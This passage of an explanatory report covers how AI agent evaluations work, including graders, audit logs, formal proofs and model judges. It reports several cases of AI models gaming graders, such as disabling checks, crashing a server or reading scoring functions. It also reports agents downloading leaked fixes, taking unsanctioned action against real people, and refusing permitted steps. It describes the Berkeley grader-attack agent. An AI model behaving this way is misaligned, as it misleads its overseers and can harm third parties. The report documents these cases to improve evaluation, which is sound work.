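# Trustworthy Evaluation of AI Outputs: Audit Logs, External Verification and Observable Outcomes

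## What does an AI evaluation consist of, and why might its result mislead?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI system that ends in a score or a finding. Someone gives the system a task and applies a rule to decide whether its output is good enough. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model, and customers and governments use them to help decide what to trust it with. How far a result can be trusted depends on how it was produced.

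### The parts of an evaluation

In an invented example, a user of a small open-source program that prints invoices complains that an order with two discount codes comes out with a negative total. The evaluators give an AI system the complaint and the program's code as it stood before anyone fixed the fault, and ask for a repair.

The central part of an AI evaluation is a model, the trained network that takes in text and produces text. Engineers let the model act by wrapping it in a scaffold, which consists of prompts, tools (here a command line and a file editor) and a loop that feeds the result of each action back to the model and requests the next one. The model and scaffold together form an agent, and the score is for the agent as a whole. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the research group Epoch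 AI in which changes to the scaffold alone raised leading models' scores on a bug-fixing benchmark by as much as 20%.

The harness is the software around the agent that runs the tasks. It sets up a sealed-off copy of the invoice program, starts the agent, records what happens and calls the grader at the end. The agent reads the complaint, finds the function that subtracts discounts, and writes out its reasoning about what is wrong, which researchers call its chain of thought. It edits four lines, tries the program on an order with two codes, sees a sensible total and stops. A run is one such attempt by one system at one task.

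The grader is whatever decides whether the run succeeded, in this case a test program. Some of its tests failed before the repair and should now pass; the rest passed before and should still pass. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real faults from open-source Python projects, works this way. If all the tests pass, the harness records a success, and the score is the share of successes over a few hundred tasks. When there is nothing to execute, the grader may be a person or a model judge, a second language model that marks the work against written criteria. A good grader checks the actual outcome and ignores the agent's account of it. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the database contains a reservation.

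The run leaves a transcript, the step-by-step record of instructions, reasoning, actions, tool results and final answer. The audit log is wider. It is the whole record that evaluators keep of an evaluation: the transcripts, but also the settings, the software versions, the grading decisions and any later changes. (Usage is loose here. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, use "log" for any record that comes from using an AI system, chatbot conversations included.)

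An agent's behavior can vary between runs, so evaluators often repeat each task, and the result then depends on how they count successes. Suppose the agent fixes the invoice fault in three runs out of four on average, and the runs are independent. If the evaluators give it three attempts and count the task as solved when any one of them works, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If all three have to work, its chance is 0.75³, or about 42%. Engineers call these two measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that customers need to work every time. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only the 98% will think the agent much more reliable than a reader who sees only the 42%.

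### What readers infer from a score

The success on the invoice task shows only that certain tests passed on a certain day. Readers want to conclude more from it, and Kirgis and colleagues separate three inferences: that the score reflects ability, that the ability carries over to real use, and that the agent did nothing harmful during the task.

An evaluation has internal validity when agents with high scores have the ability being tested and agents with low scores lack it. Suppose the invoice program contains a line that halts it whenever a total drops below zero, and the tests check only whether it halts. An agent could pass the tests by deleting that line, and customers would still receive negative invoices. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar case in its own records. OpenAI's model o4-mini had to fix a fault that made a built-in check fail.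 It disabled the check without fixing the fault, and CAISI's grader passed it.

Scores can also be too low. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers, in part because the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". With a repaired benchmark and a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%.

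A benchmark can both fail correct answers and pass incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, which estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, so correct repairs failed. Others checked so little of the requested feature that incomplete repairs passed. Over eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If the 30% estimate is right, sound tasks can account for at most 70 of those 80 points, so the best model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. It is unclear what those passes measure. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation that others adopt SWE-Bench Pro.

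Even if the repair to the invoice program is genuine, the people who maintain the program might refuse it because it is unreadable or breaks something the tests don't cover. Whether a result holds outside the test is a question of external validity, which METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures for AI coding agents (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program's code). METR, a non-profit evaluator, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes by AI agents and 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them which were which. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR scaled its results to allow for their inconsistency. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their rate of passing the tests,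 and METR concludes that roughly half of the changes that passed would not have been merged.

That figure comes from agents that had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and METR thinks better prompting might remove many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure may well be different for the models of late 2026. The study does establish that work which passed the benchmark's tests was often not good enough to use, though many people read the benchmark as if it were. One cause also affects other evaluations. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that deciding to automate grading leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can readily score.

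Whether a limitation of an evaluation affects its internal or external validity depends on what the evaluation is claimed to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a cybersecurity evaluation that cuts agents off after a set amount of computation. If its designers say it measures an agent's general capacity for attack, the cut-off makes the score wrong, which is a problem of internal validity. If they claim only to measure this model with this scaffold on this budget, the score is right but may not apply to an attacker with more money, which is a question of external validity.

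Finally, the agent may have done damage that no test looks for. It might have deleted a colleague's unfinished work to get a clean copy of the invoice program, or uploaded the customer file to a public website to try out its repair, and the harness would still record a success. Failing scores can also hide damage, since an agent that fails because of a typing error and one that fails by wiping out a branch of the code both score zero. Kirgis and colleagues found customer-service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while pursuing the task in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

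### Cheating

Deleting the line that halts the invoice program is cheating, which means scoring in a way the task's designers did not mean to allow, with or without intent to deceive. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for CAISI, divide cheating into two kinds.

In solution contamination, the agent gets hold of information that gives the answer away and that it would not have in the situation the evaluation imitates. The real maintainers of the invoice program fixed the discount fault long ago, and their fix is in the current version online. An agent with internet access can download that version and copy the four lines. OpenAI's o3 did just this on SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI had left the internet open so that agents could install the software they needed. The leak can also be local. CAISI once discovered that a solution was sitting in a configuration file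 that the agents were able to open, and that they had found it. (This is a separate problem from contamination of training data, where the model has met the benchmark before the evaluation begins.)

In grader gaming, an agent satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task, and it needs no leaked answer to do so. This is possible because the rule only approximates what the evaluator wants. For example, the evaluator may want a fault fixed, while the rule requires only that the tests pass. On CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a particular known weakness in a server, one task counted as solved when the server stopped responding. GPT-4o flooded the server with random data until it went down, without exploiting the weakness.

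In CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as solving a task in a way that spoils the measurement. For the purpose of measurement, it doesn't matter whether the model knew it was breaking a rule, because a score misleads whenever the model reaches it in a way the evaluator didn't intend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also uses the word without implying deceit, but it counts any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that the agent takes as a shortcut to its goal. AISI detected attempts in every model it tested for this. A failed attempt counts as cheating for AISI but not under Hamin and Edelman's definition, although CAISI tracks such attempts too. Failed attempts don't affect the score, but they are still informative about how the agent might behave in real use.

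Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, and that a success that depends on a quirk of the test may vanish when the setting changes. They are answering the objection that finding a fix online is a useful skill, and that nobody would mind it in real work. For the downloaded fix their answer seems right, because a new fault has no published repair to copy. The objection is more convincing in some other cases. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Opus 4.5 noticed a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the designers had planned. The grader marked this as a failure. Whether an unexpected route is cheating or good work depends on what the designers set out to measure, and they can settle that much better before the run than after it.

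### Who runs evaluations

Developers test their own models during development and before release, and OpenAI uses its results in decisions about deployment and safety. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of the leading developers, treats outside assessment as a complement to this internal work, not a replacement.

Several governments have institutes that evaluate AI, including CAISI and AISI. The International Network behind the guide for outside testers has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. METR is a prominent non-profit evaluator. Academics both build benchmarks and examine other people's, as the Princeton members of Kirgis's team do. Commercial testers include Scale AI, which found models looking up benchmark answers on the web. Their performance dropped by about 15%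 when Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

These groups overlap a good deal. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic have worked together to study cheating, and the team of Dubois and colleagues includes staff of AISI, CAISI, METR, Princeton, Cambridge and the research organisation RAND. An evaluation is therefore independent if the evaluator neither built the system nor depends on its developer, whatever type of organisation the evaluator belongs to. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They add that developers' publications rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Outsiders who want to see more need the developer's permission, and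 the developer can usually do much to shape the terms.

### What can stand behind a score

Four things can back the success on the invoice task, and each supplies something that the others lack.

Output verification means checking the model's output against something independent of the model, such as a test program, a database or a proof checker. Only output verification can establish that this particular repair gives the right totals, regardless of how the agent arrived at it.

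Only an audit log can show whether the agent worked out the fault or downloaded the answer, and what else it did to the system.

Without independent evaluation, readers have to trust the developer's claims, including the claim that it published every run.

An observable outcome is an event or measurement in the world that shows whether an output was right or useful. Only such outcomes can show that the repair did any good, for instance that the maintainers accepted it and complaints about negative invoices stopped. They are also the last evidence to arrive. Anthropic notes that monitoring a live product reveals faults that prepared tests miss, but only after those faults have reached users.

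## How is a model's output checked against something outside the model?

The test program that graded the invoice repair is one of several common checks. Evaluators also compare answers with a stored key, inspect the database or computer that an agent worked on, run a formal proof checker, or ask human experts or another model to judge the output. These graders differ in cost and in what a pass establishes, but all of them make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes on a score is easy to calculate.

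### The effect of grader error

A grader can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Let s be the system's true success rate, a the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Right answers then add s × a to the score and wrong answers add (1 − s) × b, so the measured rate m is

m = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a is 85% and b is 10%. A system that solves 60% of the tasks gets 51 points from its right answers and 4 from its wrong ones, for a score of 55%. A system that solves 70% scores 62.5%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the systems has shrunk from 10 points to 7.5. The same equation can be written m = b + s × (a − b), so this grader multiplies the gap between any two systems by a − b, or 0.75.

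| True success rate | Measured rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 55% |
| 70% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 85% |

The two errors cancel when a system's true success rate is 40%. They make weaker systems look better than they are and stronger ones look worse. Even a perfect system scores 85%, so progress on a benchmark can appear to stall while the models are still improving. The errors also shrink the gap between the 60% and 70% systems, so evaluators need about 1.9 times as many tasks to detect it with the same confidence as they would with a perfect grader.

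Evaluators who know a and b can correct the score, because s = (m − b) / (a − b). They can estimate both by having experts re-mark a sample of runs. The correction assumes that the grader errs equally often on every system, which is often false. Suppose the 60% system has learned to exploit the grader, so that 30% of its wrong answers are marked correct instead of 10%. It now scores 63% and ranks above the system that solves 70%.

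### Exact match

In exact matching, the harness compares a final answer, usually a word or a number, with a stored reference. Each comparison takes very little computation, but writing questions that have one short, unambiguous answer takes effort. Much real work, such as repairing a program or writing a report, has no such answer.

A pass shows only that the two answers agree. The model may have reasoned badly or guessed. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70%. Exact matching also rejects right answers in an unexpected format, as happened to Claude Opus 4.5 with "96.12". A looser rule would accept these but might also accept near misses. If the reference itself is wrong, the harness will mark every correct answer wrong.

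### Test programs

A test program runs the model's code and compares its behaviour with what the test's author expected. Running the test usually takes few resources, but writing good tests takes skilled labour. A pass shows that the code behaved as expected in the cases tried, but not that it would do so in other cases or that maintainers would accept it.

SWE-bench avoids most of the labour by using tests that programmers wrote for their own fixes. The agent never sees these tests. But a test written for one fix may reject another that works just as well. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems for faults like this, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified.

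OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained in the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team re-checked every problem that an engineer flagged. In 59.4% of the 138, the tests or the description had faults that made the problem extremely difficult or impossible, even for a person.

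That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If no system could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. The audit could find tests that are too strict, which turn up among the problems that models fail, but it would miss most tests that are too lax, because those would be among the 362 problems that OpenAI left out.

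The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required specific implementation details. In a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs. The benchmark tested for all three but described only one, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

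Some models passed such problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these was from Django, a web framework, and its tests required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce an original fix or details of a problem's wording, which had evidently been in their training data. A model that had memorized the original fix could therefore pass a faulty test that an equally able model would fail without it.

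OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of leaked solutions. It later withdrew that recommendation too. It pointed to its own benchmark, GDPval, as a more expensive alternative. Professionals write GDPval's tasks in private, and trained reviewers grade the results.

### The final state of a database or computer

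When an agent's job is to change something, the grader can check what changed. If a customer asked to move a flight, the harness might compare the airline's database after the run with a copy that shows the correct booking. For a task on a desktop computer, it might check that a file exists and holds the right figures. Each check is easy to run, but someone has to build a realistic copy of the system, reset it between runs and work out the correct end state for every task.

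A pass shows that the change took place, regardless of what the agent reported, and the agent can choose how to make it. But a strict comparison will fail an agent that reaches a different but equally acceptable state, for example by booking another suitable seat. A loose comparison will miss damage in parts of the database that it doesn't cover. When the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund that the policy forbids, the correct final state is an unchanged database, so an agent that crashes at the start will also pass. The expected state can also be wrong, and evaluators have found faulty tasks in τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark that grades in this way.

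### Graders that the agent can reach

Test programs and state checks often run on the machine where the agent has been working, which can leave the grading open to tampering. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that a team led by Hao Wang, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to attack the grading of eight influential agent benchmarks. The agent solved none of the tasks, but it scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a set of questions for general-purpose assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a set of tasks on a desktop computer).

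When the true success rate is zero, the measured rate equals b, so the Berkeley scores show how often each benchmark accepted wrong answers designed to pass. Most of the eight benchmarks accepted them nearly every time.

The team's main explanation is poor isolation, meaning the agent under test could interfere with the system that graded it. A related fault is letting the agent read the scoring function. In 2025, METR found that older models gamed the scoring in up to 100% of runs on certain tasks in RE-Bench, its benchmark of AI research work, where the model could see the scoring function. Wang traces such faults to the way people build agent benchmarks, often without the design stage that comes before coding in ordinary software projects.

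The Berkeley agent was designed to cheat, so its results show what cheating the graders would accept, not how often ordinary models try to cheat. The METR result is better evidence of how often they try, and Buntz also mentions that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit by itself after failing to solve a task directly. Benchmark designers can remove much of the risk by grading on a separate machine, with copies of the tests that the agent has never had access to. They can also attack their own benchmarks before release. Wang has published BenchJack, a program that scans agent benchmarks for such weaknesses.

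### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker offers the strongest guarantee of any grader. A person or model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the reader doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases it tries, a proof covers every case the theorem describes. As long as the kernel is sound, it never accepts a theorem that is false as written in Lean. It can easily reject something true, though, because it can't check a correct argument in ordinary prose until someone translates it into the formal language.

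That translation used to take a huge amount of human work. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) gives an old rule of thumb of forty hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes twenty times as long, which is the post's guess, a 166-page paper from OpenAI would have needed 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI verified its proof in Lean in 17 hours. The comparison is loose, because it sets hours of human labour against elapsed time on an unstated amount of computing, but the reduction would be enormous even if the guess were far off.

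OpenAI used formal proof on a large scale in October 2026, when it posted 722 papers by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that it withdrew three of them within 24 hours. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code and shared a sign error, the kind of slip that proof checkers are good at catching. But three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many errors remain among the other papers without code, of which there are some 400, because the withdrawals depended on who happened to look.

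Formal proof can also certify software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs and watch for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the specifications held. The proofs cover every possible input below 64 megabytes, whereas fuzzing checks only the inputs it tries.

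*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof, which is too much for anyone to read, but a proof checker can verify them without a human reader. Proof attempts that failed at first were also useful. A library that crashes on some input can't be proved crash-free, and while trying to build the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. These included a buffer overflow, a well-known type of security flaw, in the widely used library libexpat.

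### What people must still check in a proof

A proof checker cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for powers of three or more. The code looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem weaker or trivial would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

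Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that all the code did; it had posted whatever formal code it had. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper, and the code does not verify the conjecture. A reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" would naturally assume that Lean's kernel had checked the conjecture.

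A Lean expert can usually compare a formal statement with the paper easily. The comparison is harder when the statement depends on concepts missing from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that human experts have reviewed. The company Axiom Math produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked all the crucial definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is indirect. Axiom's code proves the theorem, and a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, an online collection of formalized research, similarly warns that people still need to confirm that its formal statements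 match the papers, even though Lean has accepted the proofs.

Someone also has to run the checker, which can take a lot of memory. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. It compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. There is also a small risk that the kernel accepts an invalid proof, since Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness. Anthropic reduced that risk by checking its proof with a second, independent kernel. It also compared its statement of the theorem with the one in Mathlib.

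A proof about software may not cover the property people care about. The properties proven for the 123 libraries are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 particular entry points to the libraries, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and establish that the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library could satisfy all of this and still misread every date. To prove that it reads dates correctly, someone would first have to write down exactly what "correctly" means. Some software already has such a specification. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published specification.

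### Human experts

Much valuable work has no specification or test, so evaluators ask people to judge it. Experts usually mark the work against written criteria without knowing which system produced it, and several may mark each item. Their approval shows that qualified people thought well of the output, given the time and information they had. Expert review is by far the most expensive check per item. Building SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 individual reviews, three for each of 1,699 problems, and the reviewers still missed the faults that OpenAI's larger panels found later.

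Experts also disagree, as METR's maintainers did with their own projects' earlier decisions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured disagreement on a harder kind of judgment, the quality of AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several proposals for each research question. Four experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their differences in pairs and then revised their scores. The study estimated agreement by comparing the two pairs' preferences.

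Agreement was 53% before discussion. After discussion, it was 68% among judgments that the researchers marked as strongly confident. Some disputes were over whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. The authors then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and they estimate agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77%. A more common method gives 83%, but it can be applied to only 50 of the pairs. So even on cases selected for being clear, experienced researchers disagreed about a fifth to a quarter of the time, and they would disagree more on typical proposals.

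### Model judges

A model judge can mark thousands of transcripts overnight at a small fraction of the cost of using experts. A pass means only that one model, given one set of instructions, approved the work. To check how reliable the judge is, evaluators have experts mark a sample of the same work and see how often the judge agrees with them.

The percentage of agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If 83% of conversations are safe, two people who each randomly label 83% of them as safe will agree about 72% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 0 for random labelling and 1 for perfect agreement.

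Some judges agree closely with human labels. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety evaluation of chatbots that play a companion, had people label 390 conversations as safe or unsafe and compared three model judges with those labels. Claude Sonnet 5 reached a kappa of 0.95, which implies only about six disagreements. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 0.84 and GPT-4o 0.78. A judge with a fairly high kappa can still produce a biased score. For one chatbot, the rate of unsafe conversations was 44.2% according to the human labels, 46.1% according to Claude Sonnet 5 and 36.7% according to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a developer that used Gemini as its judge would have reported a noticeably safer product.

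A judge can also fail on the cases that an evaluation is meant to find. In a small pilot, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compared a judge's labels for safety risk with the author's. They agreed 72.2% of the time, but giving the most common label every time would have scored 79.6%. The judge identified none of the 11 cases that the author had labelled as risky. On a separate question, whether the model had completed its task, it missed all 11 partial successes and marked 10 of them as full successes. The judge made these errors even though it had a description of the expected behaviour for each item. The pilot is weak evidence about judges in general, since one person wrote the items and supplied all the labels, but it is a good reason to report a judge's errors on rare and serious cases separately from its overall agreement.

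Model judges are weakest where experts also struggle. Baig and colleagues asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched experts' preference 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and experts scored an estimated 77%. Nearly all the other models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing, including some that led on general agent benchmarks. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answer the same question, models seem to give too much weight to how closely each one addresses it.

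A judge this inaccurate is of little use for comparing systems. If it accepted 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones, a 10-point difference between two systems in their share of good proposals would appear as a 2-point difference in acceptance rates, and evaluators would need more than 25 times as many proposals to detect it. Baig and colleagues think that future models could catch up with the experts, and point to Fable 5's better result on proposals that answered different questions. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

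One commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might well raise both figures, but they would still measure agreement with other experts. Nobody has carried out all the proposed projects to see which produce better research.

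## What must the record of an evaluation contain?

OpenAI learned from GPT-5.2's chain of thought that the model remembered details of Django's history. The score alone would not have shown whether the model passed from memory or by solving the problem. An audit log should hold enough for people to answer such questions later, including ones nobody had in mind during the run.

Kirgis and colleagues divide the log of a run into inputs (what the agent received before it acted), execution (what it did at each step) and outputs (what it submitted and how the grader scored it). A reader also needs to know the conditions of the run and whether the score leaves out any other runs.

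### Inputs

The inputs are the task instructions and rules, the scaffold's settings (such as its tools and stopping conditions), and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the task).

The record must contain the exact wording of the agent's instructions, because without it nobody can say whether the agent broke a rule. GPT-4o broke no stated rule when it flooded the server in CVE-Bench, although it seemed to. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the instructions had never told agents that they must exploit the specified weakness. The instructions did ban looking up "any additional information" about the weakness, so an agent that downloaded the target's source code broke this rule, although CAISI considered the download reasonable because human researchers often do the same. CAISI has since rewritten the instructions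 on both points.

Investigators of more serious incidents also need the agent's instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action counts as instructed if an attacker directed it, for instance through text planted on a web page. To classify an incident, investigators therefore need the operator's prompts and everything else the agent read during the run.

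The model's inputs may be hard to collect because they come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that serves the model. They can also conflict. Kirgis and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the benchmark's instructions about when to abstain from answering conflicted with the scaffold's prompts, and accuracy fell. Someone who had only the benchmark's instructions would have blamed the model. The safest practice is to save the complete text sent to the model, since the separate templates may not show how they were combined.

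### Execution

The execution part of the log holds the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, and the results and error messages those calls returned. The tool calls show whether the agent looked up the answer and whether it did any damage during the task.

Tool results show what the agent could have known. AgentHarm is a benchmark that tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Dubois and colleagues mention that some of its error messages included the full path of a folder called "benchmark", which gave the agent a strong hint that it was being tested. Researchers discovered this only later, and they could not have found it in a log that left out error messages.

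Recorded errors also help distinguish a weak agent from a broken setup. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and others in which adding a missing tool raised performance by over 10%.

A model can also fail because it refuses to try. When Dubois and colleagues ran Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, the scores were unexpectedly low. In several transcripts, the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. A search for words like "dangerous" and "sorry" found only some of these cases, because models refuse in many different ways. A refusal label is only as reliable as the method used to assign it, so the log needs to contain the model's full messages.

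Tool calls may not show everything that happened. If an agent runs a script called setup.sh, the command doesn't show which files the script changed or which websites it contacted. Some harnesses also log file operations and network requests from the sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the agent works.

### Outputs

The outputs are the agent's final submission and the material behind its grade. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader received, the rubric (the written marking criteria) and the grader's decision. Without these, nobody can tell whether the grade was right. The grader's input may differ from the submission, for example if the harness extracts the last number from a long response and that number isn't the agent's answer. When the grader is a model judge, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends logging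 the judge's work separately.

Saved submissions also make grading mistakes easy to correct. If a grader's rule was too strict, the evaluators can fix it and re-mark the old answers without running the model again. They should keep the original marks so that readers can see what changed.

The log should also contain the reference answer. Kirgis and colleagues found that in 9 of the 50 tasks in the airline version of τ-Bench, the actions the benchmark expected were inconsistent with the policy the agent had to follow. A reader can find such an error only by comparing the policy with the expected actions.

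### The conditions of the run

The same agent can get very different scores under different conditions. Each item below answers a question that the transcript alone may leave open.

| Item | A question that depends on it |
| --- | --- |
| Model version and provider | Did two evaluators test the same model? |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | Would the model have done better with more reasoning? |
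| Token and time limits | Did the agent fail, or did it run out of budget? |
| Network permissions | Could the agent have downloaded the answer? |
| Safeguards on or off | Was the task too hard, or did a safety filter block the answer? |
| Number of attempts and how they count | Does 98% mean one success in three tries, or success every time? |
| Version of the evaluation code | Can readers compare this score with last year's? |

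A model's name is not enough to identify what the evaluators tested. The International Network warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, one provider may set a lower limit on input length, or store the model's weights at lower precision to save memory.

Sampling settings control how the model chooses each token, the word or piece of a word that it writes next. The best known is temperature, and a higher temperature makes the choice more random. Even at a temperature of zero, output can vary between runs, for instance because of how the provider groups requests together. Other evaluators can use the recorded settings to run a similar test, but the transcript is the only evidence of what happened in the original run.

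Limits matter most for long tasks. Kirgis and colleagues report that when time-outs cut agents off, small gains in efficiency can produce large differences in accuracy. Dubois and colleagues allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt in their Cybench evaluation, with no limit on time or the number of answers submitted. Anyone comparing the result with a test that allowed one answer would need to know that submissions were unlimited, since an agent could keep guessing.

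Evaluators can easily overlook network permissions. CAISI, for example, was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators were running it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow internet access, and CAISI noticed the difference only when it read transcripts that others had posted. It now runs coding evaluations offline. In cybersecurity evaluations, it lets agents install software and visit sites on an approved list.

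### Runs that the score leaves out

Suppose evaluators make 400 runs, of which 180 succeed, 160 fail and 60 crash. The score is 45% if the crashes count as failures and 53% if the evaluators exclude them. Excluding them is fair if the provider's servers went down, but it hides real failures if the agents broke their own machines. Readers can judge this only if the log records how many runs the evaluators excluded and why. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before analysing their logs, a normal step that is easy to forget to report.

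Evaluators can also inflate a score by tuning prompts and settings on the same questions they use for the final score. They often try many combinations, and some will fit those questions by luck. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and reserving the rest for the final score. It calls tuning on the final-score questions "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this work. So that others can check for this mistake, evaluators should label each run as debugging, development or final, and list the settings they tried and discarded.

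### An example record

The invented record below comes from the version of the invoice task in which the program halts whenever a total drops below zero. It shows only the last two steps and is much shorter than a real record.

```
task:           invoice-017, attempt 2 of 3
purpose:        final test
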